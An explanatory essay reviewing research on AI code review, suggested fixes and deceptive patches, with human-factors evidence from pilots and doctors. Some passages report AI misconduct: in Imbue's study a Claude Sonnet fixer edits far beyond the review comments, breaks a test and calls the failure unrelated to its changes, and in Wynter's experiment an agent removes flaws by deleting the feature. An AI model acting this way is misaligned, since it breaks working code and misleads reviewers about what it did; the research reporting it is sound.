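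A model asked to review code and fix it can break programs that were already correct. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had one model write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems and another review them without running code. The reviewer had to return either the original or a corrected program. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude Opus 4.7's drafts, it repaired 3 of the 10 wrong ones and broke 13 of the 106 correct ones, so the pass rate fell from 91.4% to 82.8%. When Opus reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, it repaired 26 of the 33 wrong ones and broke 5 of the 83 correct ones, so the pass rate rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. Some of this contrast arises because more of Opus's drafts were correct to begin with, which left GPT-5.5 fewer programs to repair and more that it could break.

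### Running the fix to check the flag

A fix also gives a tool a second program to run, which a bare flag doesn't. Jin and Chen used this to build a filter for spurious flags. When a model rejects a program and proposes a correction, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement, then uses the results to decide whether the rejection stands. An example is the shop that should ship orders of 50 dollars or more for free, with tests at 40, 50 and 60 dollars.

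| Original: free if the order is | Suggested fix: free if the order is | Original on the tests | Fix on the tests | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | not less than 50 | passes | passes, same results | dismisses the flag |
| 50 or more | more than 50 | passes | fails | dismisses the flag |
| more than 50 | 50 or more | fails | passes | keeps the flag |
| more than 50 | more than 49 | fails | passes | keeps the flag |
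| more than 50 | 51 or more | fails | fails | asks the model again |

When both versions fail, the filter uses the benchmark's own tests instead and has the model judge again, showing it the failed tests, for up to two rounds. If the case is still unresolved, the filter keeps the original verdict.

In the row with "more than 49", the filter correctly approves the flag but also lets a deceptive fix through. If GPT-4o happened to write a test at 49.50, both versions would fail and the model would have to try again. The filter was built to correct verdicts, so a reviewer shouldn't take its approval of a flag as approval of the suggested fix.

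The filter can also dismiss a correct flag because the proposed fix is bad. Suppose the code under review checks for "more than 49", and a model rightly flags it but proposes "more than 50". The original passes all three tests and the fix fails the one at 50 dollars, so the filter wrongly dismisses the flag.

The filter reduced overcorrection. Under the full prompt, the average share of correct code that the five models rejected fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The average share of buggy code accepted rose slightly on HumanEval, from 3.7% to 4.6%, and on QuixBugs, from 14.5% to 16.5%, but barely changed on MBPP. Jin and Chen attribute the increase to buggy programs that pass the available tests, a particular problem on QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow.

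These gains depend a lot on the benchmark's own tests. The correct programs are the benchmark's reference answers, so they should pass those tests. Someone who has the tests could run the original program and skip the model and its fix. The filter still rejected some correct programs, which may be partly because of GPT-4o's extra tests. Jin and Chen acknowledge that these can demand more than the requirement does. They don't report how the filter performs with the extra tests alone, which is the result someone reviewing code in practice would want.

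In a live pull request, the project's tests have often passed before anyone reviews the code. Those tests then can't support a flag, though they can still count against a fix that breaks something. Any evidence that the flaw is real has to come from new tests, and whoever writes them needs to know what the code should do. *Abstain and Validate* (2025), a study of automated bug repair, suggests how much this knowledge helps. An AI model checking proposed patches wrongly approved 64% of the bad ones without a specification of the fix, and 28% with one. Stricter cut-offs brought both figures down to 15% or less, but left fewer bugs with any patch to show a developer.

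Comparing the two versions can still help a reviewer who has no tests. *DeepDiff* (2026) checks security patches by running the program before and after the patch on inputs that don't trigger the vulnerability. Both versions should behave the same on these inputs, so any difference is suspicious, and nobody has to write down the expected output. Suppose the shop's code is flagged for wrongly charging shipping on orders of exactly 50 dollars. The fix should change the result for those orders and no others. Changing the condition to "more than 49" would also change the result for an order of 49.50, so the comparison would show that this fix is wrong. This works only if the flag specifies exactly which inputs are affected, and many don't.

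Comparing patches with an official fix reveals differences that tests miss. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports an audit of 877 plausible patches, in which automatically generated comparisons found 260 that behaved differently from the official fix. The developers' full test suites had missed 215 of these. However, the comparison needed an official fix and often did not show which behaviour was right.

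### Detailed comments and automated fixers

Sometimes a second AI model acts on the flags instead of a person. In *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), the AI company Imbue tested three agents on real Python projects. One agent wrote a change, another reviewed it, and a third, the fixer, revised the code in response to the comments. The average score didn't change significantly, and in over 70% of trials the score didn't change at all, but some fixers did far more than the comments called for.

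In one case, Claude Opus had correctly repaired the way a browser reads colours, and the reviewer asked only for more tests. Claude Sonnet, acting as the fixer, added them but also rewrote the rounding arithmetic and broke an existing test. It described the failure as unrelated to its changes and finished.

Imbue then varied how much the fixer read. Some fixers got the reviewer's full comments, with more than 6,000 characters of reasoning, and others got summaries of under 1,000 characters. Over 64 trials on 16 tasks, Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines with the full comments and 19 with the summaries. Opus changed 11 and 9 lines, respectively. In the worst example, Sonnet responded to three modest complaints about one change by editing 4 lines when it read the summary and 113 lines across eight files when it read the full comments. The 113-line version passed 8 of 17 tests, down from 16.

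Imbue suggests that the extra analysis gave Sonnet enough material to invent its own approach and get it wrong, but this is a guess from a few cases. The analysis contained reasoning about the problem, not finished edits, so the experiment didn't test the effect of complete fixes. A complete fix might leave a fixer less to invent, or it might lead the fixer to copy its errors.

When Imbue told the fixer to address issues only when confident, or to skip those it couldn't fix safely, Sonnet's largest failures disappeared and Opus hardly changed. As with the agents that were allowed to abstain, the improvement came from making it acceptable to do nothing.

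It is less clear how much of the danger comes from revision itself. Imbue also ran the reviewer on 15 changes that already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues on eight of them, mostly requests for more tests, and only one change got worse after the fixer acted. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that 26% of the code that agents wrote while revising a fix was unneeded, compared with 20% of the code in their first fix. These figures exclude Google's Gemini Flash models. So revising may only slightly increase agents' existing tendency to write unneeded code.

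Longer feedback sometimes goes with better revisions. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) uses one AI model to criticise a web page and another to revise it. With the paper's own method of training the critic, pages revised after the longest critiques scored 54.0 on average, compared with 38.5 after the shortest. Critics trained in other ways showed weaker or irregular patterns. Critique length was not randomly assigned, so the longer critiques may have gone with pages that were easier to improve.

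### Scoring a critique by its correction

A fix can be used to grade the critic as well as to test its flag. *RealCritic* (2025) grades critics this way in mathematics. A model criticises a solution and then corrects it, and the critique scores well if the corrected answer is right. This is easier to automate than judging the critique's wording, but a critic that wrongly objects to a correct solution still gets full credit if its revision reaches the correct answer.

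*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to code review. The researchers turned 234 human review comments from 184 pull requests into tests that fail on the original code and pass once the comment is resolved. An AI reviewer comments on the same pull request without seeing the human comments, a separate coding agent revises the code in response, and the tests run on the result. Revisions based on comments from four AI review tools passed 20.1% to 32.1% of the tests, depending on the tool. The human comments score 100% because the researchers kept only those that had led the coding agent to a passing revision.

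This method scores the flag and the fix together. In one example, a database field could hold only 200 characters, and a human reviewer recommended a field type without that limit. Claude Code flagged the same limit but suggested raising it to 400 or documenting it. The coding agent's revision failed the test, so the comment counted as a miss even though the flag was right. This scoring is reasonable if the aim is better code, but it doesn't measure how many real flaws a tool finds.

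The pass rate also doesn't penalize spurious flags unless they mislead the coding agent. Claude Code had the highest pass rate, but it also made 1,336 comments, about four times as many as the 324 from OpenAI's Codex. The researchers checked 92 comments from the four tools by hand and judged 84% useful, so most of the extra comments were probably not spurious.

A fix can also pass a test for the wrong reason. In Wynter's experiment, agents reviewed and repaired 25 pull requests with planted flaws. Without the checker, Fable 5.1 removed the flaws in 80% of its 125 runs, but in 44 runs it did so by deleting the feature the pull request was meant to add. It repaired the flaws and kept the feature in only 45% of runs.

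## Experiments with programmers given candidate patches

Four controlled experiments, published between 2014 and 2024, measured how candidate patches affect people fixing bugs. Programmers worked on real bugs from open-source software, and some of them received patches from automatic repair tools. Every patch passed the project's tests, whether or not it was correct. The participants were closer to authors than to reviewers, since they had to submit working code. But many of them submitted a patch unchanged, so the experiments show how well people judge a fix that already looks finished.

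A patch also shows where the flaw is, so the measured effect of a fix depends on what the comparison group knew. That group knew the name of the faulty method in one experiment and the exact faulty line in another. In the other two, it mainly had the tests.

### A patch or the name of the faulty method

In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, Tao, Kim and colleagues (2014) gave five bugs from two Java projects to 95 people: 44 graduate students, 28 professional engineers and 23 workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Everyone had the bug reports and the tests, including those that failed because of the bug. For each bug, a participant also saw either the name of the faulty method (a named block of code), a high-quality patch or a low-quality patch.

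"Quality" here meant how acceptable 85 developers and students had found each patch in an earlier survey, not whether the patch was correct. *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* reports that the high-quality patch was correct for only three of the five bugs.

| What participants saw | Patches submitted | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the faulty method | 109 | 52 (48%) | 17.3 minutes |
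| High-quality patch | 116 | 82 (71%) | 14.7 minutes |
| Low-quality patch | 112 | 37 (33%) | 16.3 minutes |

After adjusting for the bug, the type of participant and years of Java experience, Tao and colleagues estimated that the odds of a correct submission were 3.5 times as high with high-quality patches as with the method name. The evidence that low-quality patches reduced correctness is weaker. The same analysis gave a p-value of 0.09, meaning a difference at least that large would occur about one time in eleven even if low-quality patches had no effect.

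Results varied widely between bugs. The hardest bug was a missing condition, five lines above the place where the program crashed. With the high-quality patch, 70% of submissions for this bug were correct, while nobody in the other two groups fixed it. On the easiest bug, which needed a routine check for an empty value, people who had only the method name did best. One low-quality patch deleted the faulty lines inside a loop, and people who saw it did as well as those with only the method name. Tao and colleagues suspected that this patch looked too crude to trust, which would mean that a bad patch does most harm when it looks reasonable.

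The type of aid explained about 1% of the variation in the time participants took, compared with 20% for the type of participant and 16% for the bug. Tao and colleagues took this as a sign that participants weren't just pasting patches in, which would have taken seconds. They had also discouraged pasting by warning that the patches might be wrong, saying that they were holding back extra tests, and requiring participants to justify each submission. Reviewers who can apply a suggested fix with one click usually get none of these prompts, so careless approval could well be more common among them.

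### Five patches, one of them right

Cambronero, Shen and colleagues at MIT ran a smaller experiment, described in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*. Twelve doctoral students tried to fix two bugs in C programs, one in an image library and one in a text function of the PHP language. All of them knew exactly which line was faulty. Half of the students also got five patches for each bug, one of them correct, from a repair tool called Prophet.

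Programmers given candidate patches submitted roughly as many correct patches as those without them, and took about as long. Seven of the 12 submissions from the group given patches were supplied patches with no changes, and most of those were wrong.

Screen recordings suggest why. The students spent only 21% of their time on the patches and most of the rest trying to understand the code. They also tended to avoid patches that made large changes. In the PHP bug, the right repair was to remove a whole conditional block. Prophet achieved the same effect by adding a condition that could never be true, so the block never ran. The students spent about 3% of their time on patches of this kind. In five of the 12 submissions, they stopped at the first patch that passed the tests, without changing it or trying another. All five candidate patches passed, as the instructions had repeatedly said, so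 passing could not help them choose.

With six people in each group, only a very large benefit would have shown up, and the students couldn't use debugging tools. The result doesn't contradict the gain Tao and colleagues found, because their participants saw one patch, which in the high-quality group was usually right, while four of every five patches in the MIT experiment were wrong.

### Questions that sort the patches

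A long list of patches may be more useful if people have a quick way to rule out the bad ones. *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* tested InPaFer, a tool that removes patches that conflict with a programmer's yes-or-no answers to questions about how the program should behave.

One of the bugs was in code that calculates the variance (a measure of spread) of part of a list of numbers. Two wrong patches made the failing test run a line that sets the variance to zero, which happened to make the test pass. One of them changed "if the length is 1" to "if the length is 5". InPaFer can ask the programmer whether the line that sets the variance to zero should run. Answering no removes both patches, so the programmer doesn't have to work out what is wrong with either.

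Thirty computer science students each worked on four bugs. For two of the bugs, at least one candidate patch was correct, and for the other two, every candidate was wrong. The students didn't know which bugs were which. Ten students attempted each bug in each of three conditions, and the table shows how many of them fixed it.

| Bug | Correct patches among the candidates | No patches | Patches only | Patches and questions |
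|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 26 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 of 48 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 of 8 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 of 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Total (out of 40) | | 24 | 28 | 39 |

Students with patches and questions repaired 62.5% more bugs than students with neither (39 compared with 24), and took 25.3% less time. Students with patches but no questions repaired only four more bugs than students with neither.

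The paper's conclusion that even a set of entirely wrong patches does no significant harm holds only when students also have the questions. On the two bugs with no correct patch, students with both the patches and the questions succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 15 for students with no patches and 13 for students with the patches alone. On the fourth bug, the patches without the questions cut successes from ten to five. The wrong patches for the third bug were useful because they contained pieces of the right repair.

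The questions probably helped because they made students think about what the program should do before choosing an edit, which matters for reviewers generally. In 16 of the 40 sessions with InPaFer, students said the filtering helped them understand the bug. But every student who used the questions also had patches, so it isn't clear how much the questions would have helped alone.

Newer repair tools make it harder to pick out the correct patch. In *Show Me Why It's Correct*, 28 programmers chose among patches that CURE, a machine-learning tool, had written for four bugs. Each programmer inspected one bug's patches unaided, another's with InPaFer, and a third's with iFix, a new tool that shows side by side the values the program computes under each patch. Twenty of the 28 found the correct patch unaided, 26 with InPaFer, and all 28 with iFix.

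But InPaFer's time saving almost disappeared. Programmers took 11.1 minutes with it and 11.8 unaided, compared with 7.5 with iFix. CURE's patches often differed only in small details, and InPaFer's questions left an average of 8.5 patches per bug that it couldn't distinguish. Since all the programmers had patches, the experiment compares ways of checking them and can't show whether having them helped.

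### One suggestion, right or deceptive

*Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024) reports the most informative experiment on deceptive fixes. Forty student programmers each tried to fix four bugs drawn at random from a set of nine. For one bug, they had only the code and its tests. For each of the others, they also got one suggested fix, which was either a correct one from the project's developers, a correct one from a repair tool, or a deceptive one from a repair tool. The researchers didn't tell students which kind they had, but warned them that passing the tests doesn't prove a bug is fixed. Students had about 30 minutes for each bug.

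| Suggestion | Correct patch | Wrong patch that passes the tests | Patch that fails the tests | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, tests only | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Deceptive, from a tool | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct, from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, from the developers | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

There were 160 sessions, but the rows add up to 169. For one bug, the tool and the developers had written the same patch, so that bug's nine sessions count in both of the last two rows.

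Participants produced a correct patch in 93.3% of sessions with a correct suggestion. They produced a wrong patch that passed the tests in 67.5% of sessions with a deceptive suggestion, compared with 15% of sessions with no suggestion. Correct suggestions also saved time. Students took an average of 24.9 minutes with only the tests, 23.5 with a deceptive suggestion, 19.6 with a correct suggestion from a tool and 16.6 with the developers' own patch.

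Most of the extra hidden bugs seem to have come from students who would otherwise have ended with no patch or one that failed the tests. Sessions ending that way fell from 19 without a suggestion to five with a deceptive one, while correct patches fell from 15 to eight. These open failures are less dangerous than hidden bugs because everyone can see that the bug is still there.

### Where 14,000% comes from

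Eladawy and colleagues report in their abstract that a correct suggestion from a tool raised the odds of success by 14,000%. Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. With only the tests, 15 of 40 attempts succeeded, a probability of 37.5% and odds of 15 to 25, or 0.6. With a correct suggestion from a tool, 44 of 45 succeeded, a probability of 97.8% and odds of 44 to 1, which are about 73 times as high.

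The published figure is higher because it comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between students and between bugs. Its coefficient was 4.94, which gives an odds ratio of e^4.94, or about 140 (14,000%). The probability of success rose only about 2.6 times and could not have risen 140 times, although the paper says at one point that students with a correct suggestion were about that much "more likely" to submit a correct patch. The odds ratio is also fragile because it depends on a single failure. If two students had failed with a correct suggestion, the simple ratio of 73 would have dropped to 36.

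The same paper reports that deceptive suggestions reduced the odds of success by 65%. In the raw counts, the odds fell by 58%, from 0.6 to 0.25, and the probability of success fell from 37.5% to 20%. *Show Me Why It's Correct* overstates the effect by repeating the 65% as a fall in the success rate. The fall is only weakly significant (p = 0.08). The evidence is much stronger for the rise in wrong patches that pass the tests (p < 0.0001).

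These rates allow a rough estimate of how accurate a tool has to be. Suppose a share *q* of its suggestions are correct and the rest are deceptive. If programmers behaved like these students, they would submit a correct patch in 97.8% × *q* + 20% × (1 − *q*) of sessions, which is more than the 37.5% the students managed alone if *q* is above about 22%. They would submit a hidden bug in 67.5% × (1 − *q*) of sessions, which is less than the students' 15% alone only if *q* is above about 78%. With a tool between those two levels, programmers would submit more correct patches but also more hidden bugs than they would alone.

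For comparison, Shen and colleagues' count of failures among passing AI patches would put *q* at about 81%, and the audit that found 8% wrong would put it at 92%. Both are above the second level, the first only just. The comparison is loose because the patches in those studies addressed whole issues.

### Approving a fix without understanding the flaw

After each bug, Eladawy and colleagues asked the students to explain its cause. Students failed to show that they understood the bug in 27 of the 89 cases with a correct suggestion and in 30 of the 40 with a deceptive one.

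Students who couldn't explain the bug usually submitted the suggestion anyway, about as often when it was wrong (23 of 30) as when it was right (20 of 27). This is the most direct measure of rubber-stamping in the four experiments, though short written answers are a crude test of understanding. It also suggests that people can benefit from a good fix without understanding the flaw, which leaves them unprotected when the fix is bad.

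The students had some sense that deceptive suggestions were worse, rating them 6.05 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.75 for correct suggestions from tools. One wrote that a deceptive patch was "treating symptoms rather than disease". But a doubtful patch that passes the tests may still seem better than handing in nothing, especially with a time limit. The experiment did not reward students for saying "I don't trust this fix and I don't have a better one", which is often the right answer in a code review.

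### What the comparison groups knew

| Experiment | Comparison group had | Group with fixes had | Successes: comparison group | Successes: group with fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Name of the faulty method | One patch | 48% | 71% (high quality), 33% (low quality) |
| *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* | Exact faulty line | Five patches, one correct | Roughly equal | Roughly equal |
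| *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid*, first study | Tests only | 8 to 48 patches | 60% | 70% (patches), 98% (patches and questions) |
| *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid*, second study | Ranked list of suspect lines | Patches and questions | 68% | 93% |
| Eladawy and colleagues | Tests only | One suggestion | 38% | 98% (correct, from a tool), 20% (deceptive) |

The first two experiments come closest to separating the effect of the fix from the effect of knowing where the flaw is. The MIT experiment does so more strictly, because a method may be long and a patch still shows which line to change. In the experiment by Eladawy and colleagues, some of the benefit of a correct suggestion could have come from learning where to look, but this advantage was probably small because the failing tests quickly led students to the right method.

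The second InPaFer study shows how much knowing a bug's location can matter. Twenty people, eight of them professional developers, fixed the same four bugs with either InPaFer or a ranked list of lines that might be faulty. On two bugs, the faulty line came 13th and 18th in the list, and people succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts with the list and 18 of 20 with InPaFer. On the other two, the faulty line came first and second, and people succeeded in 17 attempts with the list and 19 with InPaFer. So once people knew where the flaw was, InPaFer's patches and questions added little. But these were also the two bugs with no correct patch, so the small gain may reflect the poor patches.

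None of the four experiments can show how a suggested fix affects programmers' responses to a spurious flag, because every bug was real and a failing test proved it. In signal detection terms, the experiments measure hits but not false alarms. Eladawy and colleagues told the students to assume that the tests were correct, but one student who had a correct suggestion still decided that the test was at fault and changed it.

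### Patches from language models

The patches in the four experiments came from tools older than today's language models, and some were easy to recognise as bad. Language models write more natural code, but it can still be wrong in ways that the tests miss. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes an AI patch for the web framework Django that fixed the reported bug but also repeated a nearby line, which put duplicate entries in a list. A reviewer who checked only that the reported bug was fixed would have approved the patch.

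In *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*, Kang (2023) tested whether explanations help people judge AI patches. The system states a hypothesis about the bug, checks it with a debugger, then writes a patch and explains how it got there. Twenty participants, six of them professional developers, judged whether patches were correct, with or without these explanations. Those who saw the explanations were more accurate on five of the six bugs and took about as long. Both groups saw the patch, so the study measured the effect of adding an explanation to a fix, not the effect of adding the fix itself.

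In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned programmers to work with or without the AI chatbot GPT-4o mini. The participants tried to repair nine buggy programs in Eiffel, a language in which programs carry a precise statement of what they should do. A proof tool checked each repair against that statement, so passing a few tests was not enough.

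The group without AI solved more of the programs and submitted fewer wrong solutions, and nobody with AI solved the hardest one. Recordings showed some people repeatedly asking the model for fixes that the proof tool then rejected. Half of the AI group never pasted in any of the model's code, and pasted code ended up in a final solution only once. So with a strict checker, deceptive fixes seem to waste programmers' time rather than introduce hidden bugs. With only ten people in the AI group and 15 in the other, Huang and colleagues did no significance tests. The model they used, GPT-4o mini, is far weaker than current models.

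Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, are planning a test of deceptive fixes for security flaws. Sixty freelance developers will each repair two programs with AI help and two without, and hidden tests will check for attacks that the visible tests miss. Biolo and colleagues expect AI help to produce more patches that look fixed but aren't. In a pilot with eight doctoral students, the opposite happened. Working by hand, the students submitted two such patches in 16 attempts and fully secured the program seven times. With GPT-4o mini, they submitted none in 16 attempts and fully secured the program eight times. The pilot is too small to show much, but students said they trusted the assistant's output with little checking because they knew little about the flaws.

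Warnings may not be enough to stop people from relying on insecure AI suggestions. Biolo and colleagues summarise a 2025 experiment by Serafini and colleagues, in which 76 people used a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had rigged to recommend MD5, an insecure hash function. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame people's reliance on it.

Two studies included spurious flags, but neither compared flags with and without a suggested fix. In *Closing the Gap* (2024), 17 Microsoft developers ran an AI security tool on their own code and saw its flags, explanations and suggested fixes, with no comparison group. The paper concluded that false positives and unusable fixes made such tools impractical. According to Biolo and colleagues, only 18% of the alerts and 25% of the fixes were useful without significant problems.

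*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation for security flags and had participants propose their own fixes. The researchers scored fixes only for the 64 flags that marked real flaws. Participants proposed correct fixes for 19% of these flaws with one kind of explanation and 41% with the other, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). So the explanation that comes with a flag may affect whether people can work out a repair, even when none is suggested.

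Scoring is also a problem in newer experiments. Tao and colleagues could compare each submission with the developers' official fix, and their three judges eventually agreed on 326 of 337. When developers in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) assessed AI patches independently, their agreement was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement improved when they used a shared list of criteria.

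### Experience as protection

The evidence so far doesn't show that experienced programmers see through deceptive fixes. Tao and colleagues split the 72 participants who reported their Java experience into those above and below the average of 4.4 years. In the more experienced group, 60% of submitted patches were correct with the method name, 76% with a high-quality patch and 45% with a low-quality one. The less experienced group went from 44% with the method name to 74% with a high-quality patch, nearly matching the more experienced group. More experience improved results overall, but there was no significant evidence that it changed the effect of the patches (p = 0.55).

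Eladawy and colleagues found no significant link between programming experience and anything they measured: success, speed, the chance of submitting a patch, or the ability to rate deceptive suggestions lower than correct ones. They found this encouraging because it suggests that novices may already be able to tell good suggestions from bad ones, but it could equally mean that experienced students were no better protected against bad ones. The sample was also narrow, with 40 students who had a median of six years of programming but less than two of Java, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from experience.

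Chatting with an AI may be different, because the person has to decide what to ask and what to use. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, novices solved more programs with the chatbot than without it, while people with at least five years of programming experience did somewhat better without it. The experienced people who had the chatbot sent an average of 4.9 prompts, compared with 25 for the others, and used its output far less often. These results are only suggestive because the experiment had so few participants.

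More experienced reviewers don't seem warier of AI code either. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers on how willing they would be to accept changes that had passed automated checks without asking for more explanation. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI-written change than the human one, and 21 were more willing. The size of this gap had no significant relationship with years of code review. These answers may not match what reviewers would do in practice, since the students who rated deceptive patches lower still submitted them.

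Familiarity with the code may matter more than years of programming, since someone who maintains the code is more likely to know what it should do. None of the four experiments tested this. Tao and colleagues excluded people who knew the projects because they couldn't have separated the effect of the patches from the effect of that knowledge.

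## Experiments with pilots and doctors

Researchers in aviation and medicine have long compared the effects of telling people what is wrong and of telling them what to do. A display that reports ice on a wing works like a flag, and an instruction to lower the nose works like a suggested fix. In some of the aviation research the diagnosis could be wrong, whereas it was always correct in the experiments with candidate patches.

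### Ice during landing approaches

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 commercial pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches on which they ran into icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing problem, and nine had a command display that gave instructions for responding. Both displays relied on a "smart icing system", a kind of aid that engineers were developing at the time. Such a system uses the entire aircraft as an ice sensor by measuring in real time how ice is affecting the plane's performance and control (Bragg, Basar et al., 2002).

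Sarter and Schroeder varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the pilots were familiar with the type of icing, when the icing began and whether the autopilot was on. When the aid was accurate, pilots with either display handled the icing better than unaided pilots. When it was inaccurate, they did worse than unaided pilots, much as Eladawy and colleagues' students did with deceptive patches. The loss was especially large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

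This design is close to the one needed to study suggested fixes. One group got no aid, one got a diagnosis, one got an instruction, and both aided groups got some wrong advice. But each aided group saw only one type of display, while a code reviewer normally sees the flag and the fix together and can check one against the other. Nine pilots per group is also a small sample for comparing displays.

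The programming experiments did not settle whether knowing the material protects people from bad advice. The result for unfamiliar icing suggests that familiarity helped the pilots. The nearest equivalent in code review is probably knowing what the code should do, though recognising a type of icing is a narrower kind of knowledge.

The biggest difference between flying and reviewing code is time. A pilot on approach has to act soon and can't test an instruction first, while a code reviewer can usually run the suggested fix before accepting it. If pilots follow bad commands mainly because they have no time to check, bad fixes should do less harm in code review. But deceptive patches still misled most of the students in Eladawy and colleagues' study, who had time and a set of tests. I expect extra time to help only reviewers who have an independent way to tell whether a fix is correct.

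### Eighteen experiments, ranked

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, including Sarter and Schroeder's. Its main finding was that the more an aid does, the more it helps while it works and the worse people perform when it fails. Some of its researchers, including Wickens and Onnasch, later defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). They call the finding the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

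The experiments used very different tasks, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each one by degree of automation. Manual work ranked lowest. An aid ranked higher if it covered a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information, or if it did more within the same stage. The researchers also ranked the conditions by people's performance, treating two as tied unless the difference was statistically significant, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step. If an experiment compared three degrees and performance was significantly better only at the highest, the correlation was about 0.82. This method counts a small significant difference as much as a large one, but the researchers used it because few of the original papers reported effect sizes.

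| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the aid works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the aid breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |

Six of the experiments compared aids that only analysed information with aids that also chose an action, which is roughly the step from a flag to a suggested fix. Across these six, the correlation was 0.68 while the aid worked and −0.90 after it failed. The researchers called the step from analysing to choosing a critical boundary. They suggested that people who choose their own actions keep a better understanding of the situation, so they cope better when the aid fails.

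The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and researchers who worked on the meta-analysis had run both. The other four include Sarter and Schroeder's experiment and two similar comparisons, by Crocoll and Coury (1990) and by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007). In those two comparisons, performance generally rose with more automation while the aid was working.

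A breakdown in the meta-analysis also differs from a spurious flag, because the aid stops and people have to do the whole task by hand, as a reviewer would if the AI tool went offline. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, which it also measured with direct tests of what people knew. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two. The meta-analysis used Sarter and Schroeder's results only for performance with a working aid, so its averages don't include their finding about inaccurate commands. That single experiment is more relevant to suggested fixes than the boundary is.

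### Do the results hold for experts?

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, argued that the 18 experiments provide little evidence about complex work. All but four used students as participants. In one of the four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise and performed worse with more automation. Two others, one with military personnel and one with air traffic controllers, showed no relationship between automation and performance. Only Sarter and Schroeder's, which used commercial pilots in a full simulator, fitted the predicted gain. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the meta-analysis might predict performance on simple laboratory tasks, but that nobody had shown it could do so in a cockpit or a control room.

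They also doubted that real automation can be ranked on one scale. They cited an American aviation report on airlines that had started with rigid definitions of automation levels. Several dropped them after finding that pilots combine the autopilot and other functions in ways that don't fit a single ranking. AI code review has a similar problem. A tool that flags a flaw, suggests a fix and tests it does more than one that only suggests the fix, but it also gives the reviewer more evidence for checking the fix.

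In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), licensed nuclear operating crews worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator, with different degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. Neither workload nor performance when something failed changed as expected.

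Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the simulated plant failed to close while the procedure system kept working and giving good support. A working aid for managing faults could easily improve how crews handle a stuck valve. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during a failure. Its test of awareness asked crews which readings were important, but not what the readings were. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference. As automation increased, crews reported more of the problems that the lumberjack effect predicts. Wickens and colleagues accepted that the meta-analysis included few real operators, and they said it was an open question whether its findings apply to real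 work.

I think the point about the valve resolves most of the dispute over suggested fixes. The nuclear crews were like reviewers who get a true flag with a correct fix, and nobody denies that such help is useful. Their results can't show what happens when the advice is wrong. Sarter and Schroeder did test wrong advice on professionals, so the complaint about students doesn't apply to their study.

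### Telling doctors what to prescribe

Medicine has far more trials. Clinical decision support is software that reads a patient's record and prompts the doctor, for example to order a test or avoid a drug. *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas, 2005) reviewed 70 randomised trials to identify features of the systems that worked. One feature was giving a recommendation as well as an assessment. An assessment might read "Patient is at high risk of coronary artery disease", and a recommendation would add that the doctor should start a beta blocker, a heart drug. Adding a recommendation to an assessment is almost exactly like adding a suggested fix to a flag.

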